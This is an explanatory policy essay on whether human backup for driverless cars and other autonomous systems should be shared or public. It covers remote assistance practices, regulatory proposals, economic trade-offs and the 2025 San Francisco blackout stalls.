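# Should human backup for autonomous systems be shared public infrastructure?

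## What is human backup, and who provides it now?

Human backup means the people who stand ready to advise, take over from or stop an autonomous system that cannot proceed safely alone. Driverless cars and trucks depend on it, as do many robots and software agents. Most of these people now work for the deployer (the company or agency that runs the system and answers for its use) or its contractors. The alternatives include a common technical standard, a service the companies own jointly, and a public service modeled on emergency dispatch. Whether any of these would be better depends on what the work involves.

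Most of the evidence comes from robotaxis, because their operators have had to describe their human backup in public. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions to seven American companies. The collected replies begin with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the trucking company Aurora. The letters from Waymo and Tesla are the most detailed.

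### A request for help, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a driverless car approaching oddly arranged traffic cones at a construction site. The cones close a lane, but the driving software cannot determine which one, so it sends a question to an operations centre. Passing a decision from a machine to a person in this way is called an escalation.

Waymo's system sends the question to an available remote assistant certified for that type of request. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The assistant may reply by marking a lane as closed or asking the car to use a particular lane. In the hardest cases, the assistant draws a suggested path for the car.

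Meanwhile the software keeps working from its own sensors. In the great majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone replies, according to the letter from Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations. Replies take seconds on average, McNamara wrote. When one arrives, the software compares it with the scene at that moment and accepts, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's recorded examples, the car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Sometimes the car stops, and it may then resume by itself or need a roadside crew to drive it away. After replying, the assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request from whichever vehicle sends one.

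Other companies' systems work differently. A Motional car stops first, then sends its own plan to the assistant, who can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. Interiano told the senator that Aurora's safety rules also require a truck to be able to make a safe manoeuvre unaided, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody replies.

### The terms, and where they blur

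In remote assistance, as in the construction-site example, a person answers a machine's request with information or advice but does not steer it. In remote driving, a person directly controls a vehicle's steering, braking or acceleration from a distance. The engineering body SAE International distinguishes the two in its standard J3016, which *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) quotes. Under the standard, a person who performs any part of the "dynamic driving task" in real time from elsewhere is driving remotely. That task includes recognising what is on the road as well as handling the vehicle from moment to moment.

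The second half of that definition causes trouble, because if recognising objects is part of driving, an assistant who tells the car that a shape in the road is a plastic bag has done some of the driving. The *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* notes that, formally, an assistant cannot supply such a label. In practice, assistants routinely give this kind of help. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a long-standing critic of the industry's safety claims, gives other examples: interpreting the hand signals of someone directing traffic, judging whether a shape is a person, and deciding whether a car may move after a crash (Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*). He also describes a January 2024 case in which a Waymo car ran a red light on an assistant's mistaken instruction. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in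 reaction, though nobody reported an injury.

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would disregard dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, contrasts this with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. Two incidents can't show how often this happens, but they suggest where the software is less able to reject bad advice. The car can refuse a path with a cyclist in it because its sensors detect the cyclist. When it sends a question about a traffic light it could not read, it has much less to check the answer against.

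So the companies' assistants do not steer, as the companies say, but they do sometimes make driving decisions, as Koopman says. Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* summarises roughly the same position, which he reached with the technology journalist Junko Yoshida. French law avoids some of the difficulty by using a single category of "remote intervention", which includes instructing a vehicle to change its route. Only an authorised person with a licence for that class of vehicle may intervene, according to DGITM (2024), the transport ministry's infrastructure directorate.

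Monitoring is yet another job, in which a person watches continuously and has to notice trouble without a prompt. Waymo insists that its assistants do not do this. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is a less clear case. According to its letter, its staff monitor the fleet but take part in a decision only when the software sends a request.

A vehicle that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as parked at the roadside. The term is slightly misleading, because the risk depends on where the vehicle stops and what it does to get there. In San Francisco in 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, struck a pedestrian, misread the crash and began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. Koopman notes that the car had sent an alert to its operations centre but did not wait for a reply. Human backup was available but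 made no difference because the software did not detect that it needed help.

Field response is help on the spot, such as moving a stalled vehicle or directing traffic around it. The company's own staff do not always provide it. During a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a road in the middle of a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer scanned a code on the car's side to reach Waymo's staff, got in after about half a minute, and needed nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance had found another route, and police reported no serious consequences. Waymo's staff helped by phone, but a public employee cleared the road, so to that extent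 part of human backup is already a public service.

### Six roles

Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, part of his collaboration with Yoshida, divides the human work into six roles, each with an on-site and a remote version. Koopman considers "assistant or driver?" the wrong question because it leaves out most of the people involved.

| Role | What the person does | On site | Remote |
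|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the machine's motion | Driver at the wheel | Remote driver |
| Supervisor | Watches continuously and intervenes unprompted | Safety driver | Monitor with a stop button |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan | Occupant who confirms a lane change | Assistant who reads a traffic light |
| Responder | Deals with an incident outside the software's abilities | Roadside crew, police | Staff who talk to police after a crash |
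| Standby | Waits, alert, to take up another role | Crew on call | Assistants between requests |
| Maintainer | Charges, cleans, repairs and diagnoses | Depot mechanic | Technician who assesses a fault warning |

A supervisor must spot the problem before it happens, while a decider can rely on the software to send a request. Relying on requests lets a small staff serve a large fleet, but if the software misses a trigger, nobody steps in, as in the Cruise case. A decider handles well-defined questions such as "Is that light red?", but once the request amounts to "what now?", the person has become a responder and needs broader training and, often, the power to send someone. A call can go from the first kind of request to the second within a minute.

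Koopman adds an argument about responsibility that bears on the definitions. If the person's answer changes what the vehicle does, the person has taken part in the decision, and if it changes nothing, there was no reason to ask. McNamara's letter partly answers this by explaining that Waymo's software sometimes requests context as an extra safeguard, even when it could confidently proceed. That would explain some requests with no visible effect, but not the requests where the person's answer determined what the vehicle did.

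The decider's role is the same for software that has no body. Suppose a company's software agent prepares to delete a set of customer records. The trigger is a rule that holds the command back. The agent's interface then shows an employee the command and asks whether to run it. The employee is the person in the loop, and the authority to act is the employee's permission to approve, change or refuse the command. A held command is less likely than a stopped car to obstruct emergency services, but the parts are the same. At the construction site, the trigger was the cones, the request was the question about the lane, the person was the assistant, and the authority was the assistant's power to mark a lane closed.

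### Who does the work in 2026

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant to about 43 vehicles, but the fleet includes cars that are parked or charging, so the number of moving cars per assistant is lower. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes about 290 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness.

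The same figures also imply a limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy seats staffed around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride can have used at most about a minute and three-quarters of an assistant's time, including time spent waiting between requests. Outsiders can only estimate limits like this because the companies refuse to disclose how often their staff intervene.

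The ratio also dates from February, when Waymo operated in six American cities. By August it operated in 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), so the fleet and the staff have probably both changed. McNamara expected requests per mile to keep falling, in which case staff numbers would grow more slowly than mileage.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines, where outside vendors run the operation under Waymo's supervision. The Philippine staff must hold a local driving licence, pass an English test and retrain every six months. The most senior assistants form an Event Response Team, which works only from the United States. It handles collisions, talks to police and passengers, arranges towing and gathers data for regulators. In Koopman's terms, the members of this team are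 remote responders and the other assistants are deciders.

The Philippine centres became a political issue after a Senate hearing on 4 February. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that Markey has since asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, was impatient with the reaction. Several people had contacted him as though Waymo had confessed to something shameful, but he thinks people should be able to discuss the partnership between humans and automated vehicles as something normal.

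No other company in the inquiry uses staff abroad. The table combines the companies' letters with the follow-up answers that Markey's office collected.

| Company | Where the assistants work | Can they drive remotely? | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it |
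| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | United States | No | Worst case 333 |

Under Tesla's exception, staff may take the controls only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Tesla says this is meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field crew. Waymo has a tool close to remote driving, which lets a member of its Event Response Team prompt a stopped car to creep off a high-speed road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo does not count this as remote driving and had never used it outside training.

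Working conditions and training also vary a lot between companies. Aurora runs 12-hour shifts, day and night. Most of May Mobility's assistants work between 7:45 a.m. and 6 p.m., with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains its assistants for about 60 days. Waymo certifies its staff separately for each type of request, so an assistant there may not be qualified to handle every type.

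Remote assistants are a small part of the workforce behind a robotaxi. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises work by researchers at George Washington University, who found that automation splits a taxi driver's tasks among several jobs, including field response, cleaning, maintenance and customer support. In an earlier cost model from the same university, replacing taxis with robotaxis cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 per cent. Even at the top of that range, about a quarter of the jobs would remain, and many of them require someone to be near the car.

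Better software is changing what the assistants do. About 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but only about 6 per cent did by 2026. These figures are shares, so they do not show that the total number of interactions fell. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, predicted that companies would not remove people completely this decade and probably not in the next. Driving software has improved quickly since then, and his forecast for the next decade could easily prove too cautious. But all seven companies still had people on duty when they wrote to Markey.

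### Why delay matters more for driving than for advice

A remote driver sees the road after a delay, and the driver's commands take time to travel back to the car. Remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds, according to research cited by Markey's office. A car at 30 mph covers about four metres in that time. With Waymo's overseas delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car at that speed would move nearly seven metres between the event and the correction, even if the driver reacted instantly. At 10 mph it would move a little over two metres, which is presumably one reason for Tesla's speed cap.

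Delay matters less for advice, because the software keeps control and the vehicle is often stopped or moving slowly when it sends the request. A quarter-second transmission delay also adds little to an exchange that takes several seconds, most of which the assistant spends looking at the scene and entering a reply. Waymo says it does not design these requests to help avoid collisions.

Markey's office is less reassured because several companies' vehicles pull over when the connection fails, which it reads as an admission that they rely on timely help. The vehicles do rely on help to continue the journey, but they rely on it for safety only if they can't find a safe place to stop on their own. The Austin car had stopped in front of an ambulance. Some advice also goes out of date faster than other advice. Cones will probably be in the same place five seconds later, but a traffic light or a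 school bus's stop sign may have changed. The office notes that no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

Distance has only a modest effect on delay. Waymo's two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay to the vehicles, while its Philippine centres add a tenth of a second. A centre that gave only advice could therefore serve vehicles across a continent. Remote driving above very low speeds would need a much faster connection, and field response still needs someone close enough to reach the car.

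## What arrangements are possible, and who argues for them?

Advice can come from far away, but field responders have to be nearby, so the parts of human backup don't all need the same owner. A proposal to share human backup could therefore mean several things. Two companies could adopt a common message format without sharing any employees. A company can also use outside staff and share nothing else, as Waymo does in the Philippines.

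### Four layers

The interface is the format for a machine's requests for help and the replies it receives. A driverless car, for example, can send live video and a question, and a person can reply that a lane is closed or suggest a path. Routing determines which assistant gets which question and which car waits. The staff layer covers who employs, trains and certifies the assistants. Authority is the power to decide what the machine does next, by approving its plan, ordering it to stop, or getting in and driving it away.

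In ordinary transport, one layer of a system is sometimes shared while the others stay separate. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, the law professors Smith and Wansley mention several examples, including London's Oyster card, which works on services run by various operators, and a common data format that Los Angeles developed for transport companies. In both cases the companies share an interface but keep separate staff. Authority can also be transferred on its own. Smith and Wansley would let emergency officials temporarily control how companies deploy their robotaxis during an evacuation, while the cars, software and staff remained private.

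Legal responsibility can be assigned independently of these layers. Bryant Walker Smith, the first of the two professors, told a Senate hearing that "the companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*. On that view, a company would still be responsible for its cars' behaviour if another firm or a city employed the assistants.

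### Five arrangements

The table shows who would control each layer under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Interface | Routing | Staff | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary service | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer or its contractors | Deployer |
| Proprietary service under public rules | Deployer, within minimum standards | Deployer, perhaps with limits on response time | Deployer, with rules on training or location | Deployer, except where the law gives officials priority |
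| Competing providers behind a shared interface | Standards body | Deployer picks a provider, which assigns the requests | Competing providers | Deployer, which delegates some of it by contract |
| Industry cooperative | Members jointly | Cooperative | Cooperative | Members, under common rules |
| Public operator | Public agency | Public agency | Agency or its contractors | Agency, within legal limits |

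These five types are simplified. Public rules could apply to any of them, and a city might use one arrangement for daily questions and another for disasters. American robotaxi companies currently sit somewhere between the first two. California, for example, requires permits. But according to Senator Markey's office, when he wrote to the companies in February 2026, they faced no standard for the delay between vehicle and assistant, and only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States.

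### Four economic terms

Economists use "public good" narrowly to mean something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that a supplier can't easily withhold from people who don't pay. A published interface specification nearly fits this definition, but an answer to a car's question about traffic cones doesn't, because an assistant helping one car can't help another at the same moment, and the provider can turn away a company that hasn't paid. Most of the daily work of backup is therefore an ordinary private service, however important it is for safety, and companies have their own good reasons to buy or provide it.

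A club good is something a supplier can restrict to members, who can enjoy it together until it gets crowded. If ten delivery-robot companies pay for a reserve of trained assistants, on a normal day all ten are assured that someone is available, and one company's membership takes nothing from the others. If a storm strands every robot in the city, the companies have to compete for the same few people, so an industry cooperative works much better on normal days than in a storm.

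An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. For example, in December 2025 a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent so many confirmation requests at dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked junctions. The city's emergency dispatchers struggled to find out from Waymo where the cars were, and one spent nearly an hour on hold, according to *Make Room for Robots*, an essay by Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

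Most of the people stuck behind those cars were not Waymo's customers, which affects how many assistants a company will hire. Suppose, with invented figures, that one more assistant on standby costs $50 an hour, saves the company $30 in expected lost rides and saves everyone else $40 in expected delay. The company won't hire the assistant, even though the total benefit of $70 exceeds the cost. Smith and Wansley argue similarly that a profit-maximising company will own fewer robotaxis than an emergency would require, because the extra ones would sit idle on ordinary days. A staffing rule, a fee for blocking roads or a subsidy could each lead companies to hire more assistants, and none of them requires a public agency to employ the assistants itself.

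A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Backup for small fleets comes closest to this. Keeping one seat staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about four full-time people, whether the company has five robots or forty. Five small companies with a seat each need about 21 people, while a joint centre with two seats needs eight or nine. The saving would be much smaller for a large company like Waymo, which has dozens of assistants on duty at any time. A single national provider is therefore hard to justify on cost alone. This is also a problem for a cooperative, because the company with the most staff and experience has the least reason to join.

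### Why a company might keep the work to itself

Waymo certifies its assistants for each type of request, which suggests a good case for proprietary backup. An outside centre would have to train people in every maker's types of request, and retrain them whenever the software changed.

A company that runs both the software and the human backup can also remove the cause of a surge in requests for help. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reported that after the blackout, Waymo began giving its whole fleet information about power failures so that the cars could pass unlit traffic lights more decisively. A separate provider could have answered requests faster or told the maker about the pattern, but it could not have updated the cars itself.

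The same episode counts against leaving everything to the company. Waymo said that its confirmation process dated from early deployment and that it was now adjusting the process to its current scale. Outsiders have no figures on requests for help, so they had little chance of noticing beforehand that the fleet had outgrown the process.

Smith and Wansley add an argument for keeping systems separate. They argue that companies that develop their software independently are less likely to share the same weakness, and that if hackers ground one fleet, a competitor can carry the stranded passengers. Their argument concerns driving software and cybersecurity, and they do not apply it to backup. But a failure at a shared backup centre could similarly affect every company that depends on it.

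### Private staff under public rules

Most people who have taken a public position want companies to keep providing human backup, but under more outside control. They disagree about how much the rules should specify.

Matthew Wansley would leave companies the most freedom. Solum (2026), *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*, recommends his forthcoming law journal essay, *Backroom Drivers*, and includes its abstract. Wansley uses the term "remote facilitators" for both assistants and remote drivers. He considers the work of both safety-critical because the connection can lag or drop, a surge of requests can overwhelm the staff, and a person can misread the scene or get tired. He wants regulators to expose unreasonable risks early but let each company choose how to manage them. He proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing, which means restricting where the vehicles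 can go during a crisis.

In an adversarial audit, the auditor tries to make a system fail. To test backup, an auditor might show a remote assistant out-of-date video, or arrange for a car on a test track to receive a wrong answer about a traffic light and see whether the car acts on it. For simulations, the joint article with Smith describes exercises that would test whether companies could cope with abnormal roads, lost connections and staff shortages. It also raises the question of whether robotaxis would still function if their remote assistants were overwhelmed. This approach does not require a set number of staff, so one company might pass with a large reserve of people and another with software that seldom needs human help.

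Senator Markey wants the government to specify more. In March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) promised a bill with standards for where assistants work, how much delay is allowed in their connection to the vehicle, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. He mainly argues that, without such standards, each company has decided for itself how much delay is safe. His office also warned that hostile actors might physically take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. That overstates what Waymo's Philippine assistants can do, since they cannot steer. But an assistant's mistake has already sent a car through a red light, so a hostile person in the same job could presumably do some harm.

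Of Markey's standards, a requirement to hold an American driving licence looks easier to write than a limit on delay, which would have to come before the research that could justify it. A sensible licence rule would still need an exception for people who can't get a licence because of a physical disability. According to a footnote in the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a few of Motional's assistants are in this position, and they may be perfectly able to judge a photograph of a junction.

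Senator Markey has introduced two related bills. The AV Safety Data Act of January 2026 would require the federal road safety regulator to collect figures on mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries, according to Markey's office (2026). The Stay in Your Lane Act of December 2025 would restrict driving systems to conditions in which they are safe, which might reduce the need for backup.

Counts of stoppages may be more useful than counts of how often staff intervene, which Markey has pressed the companies for. Koopman warns that measuring requests for help works against safety if a company feels pressure to keep the number low, because a car that should ask for help may then proceed without asking. A stoppage is at least a problem in itself for other road users. But pressure to reduce stoppages could also make cars less safe if it encouraged them to keep going when they should stop.

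Koopman and Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and used to advise the federal regulator, think operators should need extra permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Cars that run the same software can all fail at once, and a city can work around three stalled cars much more easily than 300. Koopman told Reuters, in the story that Insurance Journal carried, that regulators should respond to a badly handled blackout by demanding proof that the company could cope with an earthquake. The threshold for extra permits is hard to choose, because 50 cars in a small town centre might block more traffic than 500 spread across Los Angeles.

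Cummings also wants the federal government to make sure that "backup remote operations" exist in case of a catastrophic failure. A second company centre, a contract with another firm, or a reserve that several companies share might satisfy her. Her demand is about capacity, so it is compatible with almost any of the five arrangements.

Legislators have also proposed rules for incidents on the street. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses a state bill that would set requirements for remote assistants, "local incident technicians", emergency procedures and manual override systems, enforced through civil penalties. In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin, who had introduced the House version of the data bill, proposed the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets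 robotaxis* (2026) reported supporters' claim that the act would set nationwide standards to keep autonomous vehicles from impeding emergency operations. San Francisco's leaders backed it, which is unsurprising after the blackout.

Moe and Andrews go further towards sharing. In their Issues in Science and Technology essay, they recommend that each city set up a single point of contact for incidents with robots, a public registry of authorised deployments, and a standing channel for officials and emergency services to use when whole fleets fail. They argue that cities can start on this without new state or federal powers. This would make a small part of the routing public, since a dispatcher dealing with a blocked street would know whom to call, but the companies would keep their staff.

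They also suggest that policymakers consider reserve capacity requirements or minimum staffing ratios, comparing these with staffing in air traffic control towers and with the backup power that federal rules require of telecoms companies. A ratio is easy to check but goes out of date quickly. If one assistant for every 40 cars is right this year, and next year's software needs help half as often, companies will have to pay some assistants to wait. That might be a reasonable way to keep a reserve, but the regulator should then decide how large a reserve it wants and say so. Wansley's simulations avoid this problem because they test the result, but they depend on someone thinking of the right emergency. A test in which every traffic light in San Francisco went dark would probably have exposed Waymo's weakness, while one with a few flooded streets might well have missed it.

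### Buying help from a specialist

Companies could also buy help from a firm that serves many makers. *Tele-operated Driving White Paper* (2021), from 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, describes shared remote assistance or remote driving from a central location, and predicts that it would cut labour costs because it needs fewer drivers. An older trade article, Mobility Engineering's *Far and Away*, covered Phantom Auto, a remote-operations company that saw growth in delivery robots. It also reported a prediction that staffing the centres would be difficult enough to be a significant barrier to entry and might keep carmakers out. Carmakers would then need to hire specialists, but the difficulty of staffing would also limit the number of specialists.

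A start-up called Fallback AI now offers this kind of backup for robots in general. Typical problems are a pallet in the way, a closed door or a cable on the floor. A stuck robot "dials" the company, which promises to connect a certified human pilot in under two seconds. The pilot takes over, solves the problem and hands control back to the software. The company ranks pilots by their performance in simulations based on real failures. The customer pays by the minute and receives a labelled recording of each session, which it can use to train its robots. These recordings partly address the objection that relying on an outside provider would keep customers from using failures to improve their software.

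The service is in private beta, a trial with selected users, and the company's website names no customers and reports no results. The company is trying to create this market, but there is no evidence yet that its service works. The service would also be only partly shared. Several makers would use the same pilots and routing, but Fallback AI would own the interface, so a customer that wanted to leave might have to rebuild its connection for the next provider. A common standard would let the customer switch to a competitor within a day.

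Pricing is another problem, because customers pay only while a pilot is operating their robot, and pilots earn money only when a robot requests help. That suits a warehouse with an occasional stuck robot. But pilots held in reserve for an emergency would spend most of their time waiting, and nobody pays for that time. A specialist that served emergency needs would probably have to charge for keeping pilots available as well as for the minutes they work.

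### If one company dominates

Independent providers need customers, so their prospects depend partly on how many robotaxi companies survive. Smith and Wansley think there may be very few, because a robotaxi company has to spread the fixed cost of its driving software over a large fleet, and more riders mean fewer empty miles between trips. Waymo carried 22 per cent of ride-hailing trips within San Francisco in late 2025. Uber and Lyft have limited room to abuse their position because passengers can drive or take a taxi or the bus. A monopoly would be more dangerous if robotaxis displaced those alternatives.

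Their first remedy is competition. Any company that meets the safety requirements should be able to enter the market with as many cars as it likes. Riders should be able to cancel a subscription at any time for a proportionate refund, so that an established company can't lock them in. Small companies should be able to sell rides through other firms' apps, and it may be wise to require a dominant company to do so.

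In case competition fails, Smith and Wansley would require companies to report every fare to the regulator and to ignore a rider's past choices when setting prices. They accept that either public ownership or utility regulation would reassure riders about coverage, fares and waiting times, but prefer to avoid both because of the harm to competition and innovation. They would still keep the power to set fares as a threat and a last resort.

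This affects the choice of arrangement, although none of it is a proposal for sharing backup. In a city with six robotaxi companies of similar size, the members of a cooperative would have comparable needs and votes. If one company ran nine out of ten cars, the cooperative would largely be that company's backup service, and the few other members might reasonably worry about who controlled it. Public rules would work in either city.

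### Joint ownership and public operation

A cooperative would let companies share the expense of a reserve of standby staff that each would find too expensive alone. Because they would own the service, they would have less reason to fear its prices than a supplier's. Smith and Wansley propose a similar arrangement for vehicles in their plan for emergency fleets. Officials would decide how many robotaxis the state's emergency plans require, and regulators would divide the obligation to provide them among companies by market share, possibly with a subsidy for the idle cars. Smith and Wansley point to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines commit aircraft for government use in an emergency. Extending the idea to remote assistants would be a new proposal and harder to carry out, because passengers can ride in any company's vehicle, but an assistant trained on one maker's system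 may be no use to another.

No one discussed here proposes that a public agency run the whole service. Miller comes nearest, complaining that regilators have been slow to treat remote assistance as "public infrastructure" that needs coordinated planning, but planning a service is much less than operating it. He also compares the assistants' work with air traffic control, which in the United States is mostly a federal job, but he does so to explain that the assistants guide the cars without steering them. The comparison is less helpful on who should employ them, because controllers have to keep rival airlines' aircraft apart, so someone must be in charge of them all, whereas an assistant usually helps one car with one question.

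The argument for a public operator therefore has to be reconstructed, and it might go like this. The people most harmed by a stalled fleet are often not its customers, so they have no contract through which to demand more staff. The worst failures could hit several companies on the same day, when the fire service needs one number to call and one map of the stopped vehicles. Somebody then has to put an ambulance route ahead of a thousand waiting passengers, and a public official has a better claim to make that decision than a company employee. Public workers already do part of the job. After the blackout, one San Francisco supervisor asked whether the city's first responders should be expected to act as "roadside assistance" for a company worth billions. A public service could at least plan for that work and bill the companies for it.

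These premises are plausible, but most of them support something smaller than a public workforce. Harm to outsiders justifies rules and fees. The need for one number to call justifies a public contact point like the one Moe and Andrews recommend, and the ambulance case justifies letting officials order vehicles out of the way. The remaining argument for public staff is that a city may want people on standby for a rare disaster when no company will pay for them. Even those people would need training on every maker's system and enough ordinary calls between disasters to stay in practice.

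## Would shared staff cope better when many machines ask for help at once?

A shared centre could lend one company's spare assistants to another that has more requests than its own staff can handle. How much that would help depends on what caused the surge and how many companies it affects at once. The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 is the best-documented case, mostly because state regulators and city supervisors pressed Waymo for details afterwards.

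### The San Francisco blackout

The substation fire was in the Mission district, and traffic lights began to fail at about noon. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. Their software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

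At some junctions, though, cars sent remote assistants a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Cars don't wait for an answer to most of Waymo's requests, but they did for these. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their normal volume, replies slowed, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

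Waymo's protocol may partly explain the delay of nearly an hour. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at the company, told a city hearing in March that the protocol was to get riders to their destinations, so Waymo did not immediately cancel trips. The Voice of San Francisco also reported that the power company's estimates for restoring service were too optimistic. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right, at least for the last hour, when requests were piling up and the cars were still carrying passengers.

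Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is a count of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so we can't tell from the count how much delay the backlog caused.

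The harm to emergency services is clearer. According to SFCTA, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, but the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too, so the city could not easily report the cars stranded by the backlog. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly and got an answer almost at once.

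The public learned most of this slowly. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline at a conference with the regulator on 9 January. It released the figures three weeks later. At the March hearing it still would not say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

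### Was the problem too few people?

For a rough estimate from the published figures, suppose that every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, and that each had taken a full minute of an assistant's time. Both assumptions are probably too high. Those 7,000 minutes of work would have kept about 11 assistants busy if the requests had been spread evenly over 11 hours. Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide two months later. If all the requests had come in a single hour, they would have needed about 117 assistants.

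So the average workload was modest, and the trouble came from the timing of the requests. The calculation leaves out cars that asked for help and never got across, and some assistants were busy with other cities or may not have had the right certificate. Even so, it suggests that how the queue was handled mattered as well as how many people answered it.

Within days of the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies often have poor systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can answer, and that delays can then grow beyond what the shortage alone would cause. He noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking other Waymo cars. If assistants answer in order of arrival, the third car in a line may get permission to go while the first is still waiting, and the answer is wasted. Smith was speculating, but Waymo later told the supervisors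 that it had created a system for ranking problems by urgency.

He also suggested that the cars might have lost contact with their assistants. The outage knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blamed the backlog, so lost connections were probably a smaller part of the problem, if they contributed at all. In an earthquake, lost connections could easily be the bigger problem, and extra assistants can't help a car they can't reach.

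Waymo's main fix is to tell its cars about power failures, which reduces the number of requests for help. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns staff when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, also wanted more staff, particularly a workforce that could expand quickly in an emergency.

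### Two later stoppages in the same city

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. According to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that some drivers were stuck behind the Waymo cars for over three hours.

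Waymo blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures when its robotaxis stalled on July 4. Some cars left once the traffic cleared, but others ran out of battery while idling and crews had to tow them, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Nobody has reported a backlog of requests like December's. A remote assistant can't recharge a battery or move a crowd, so a larger pool of assistants would have made little difference. Tow trucks would have helped, and so would deciding that afternoon to keep most of the cars away.

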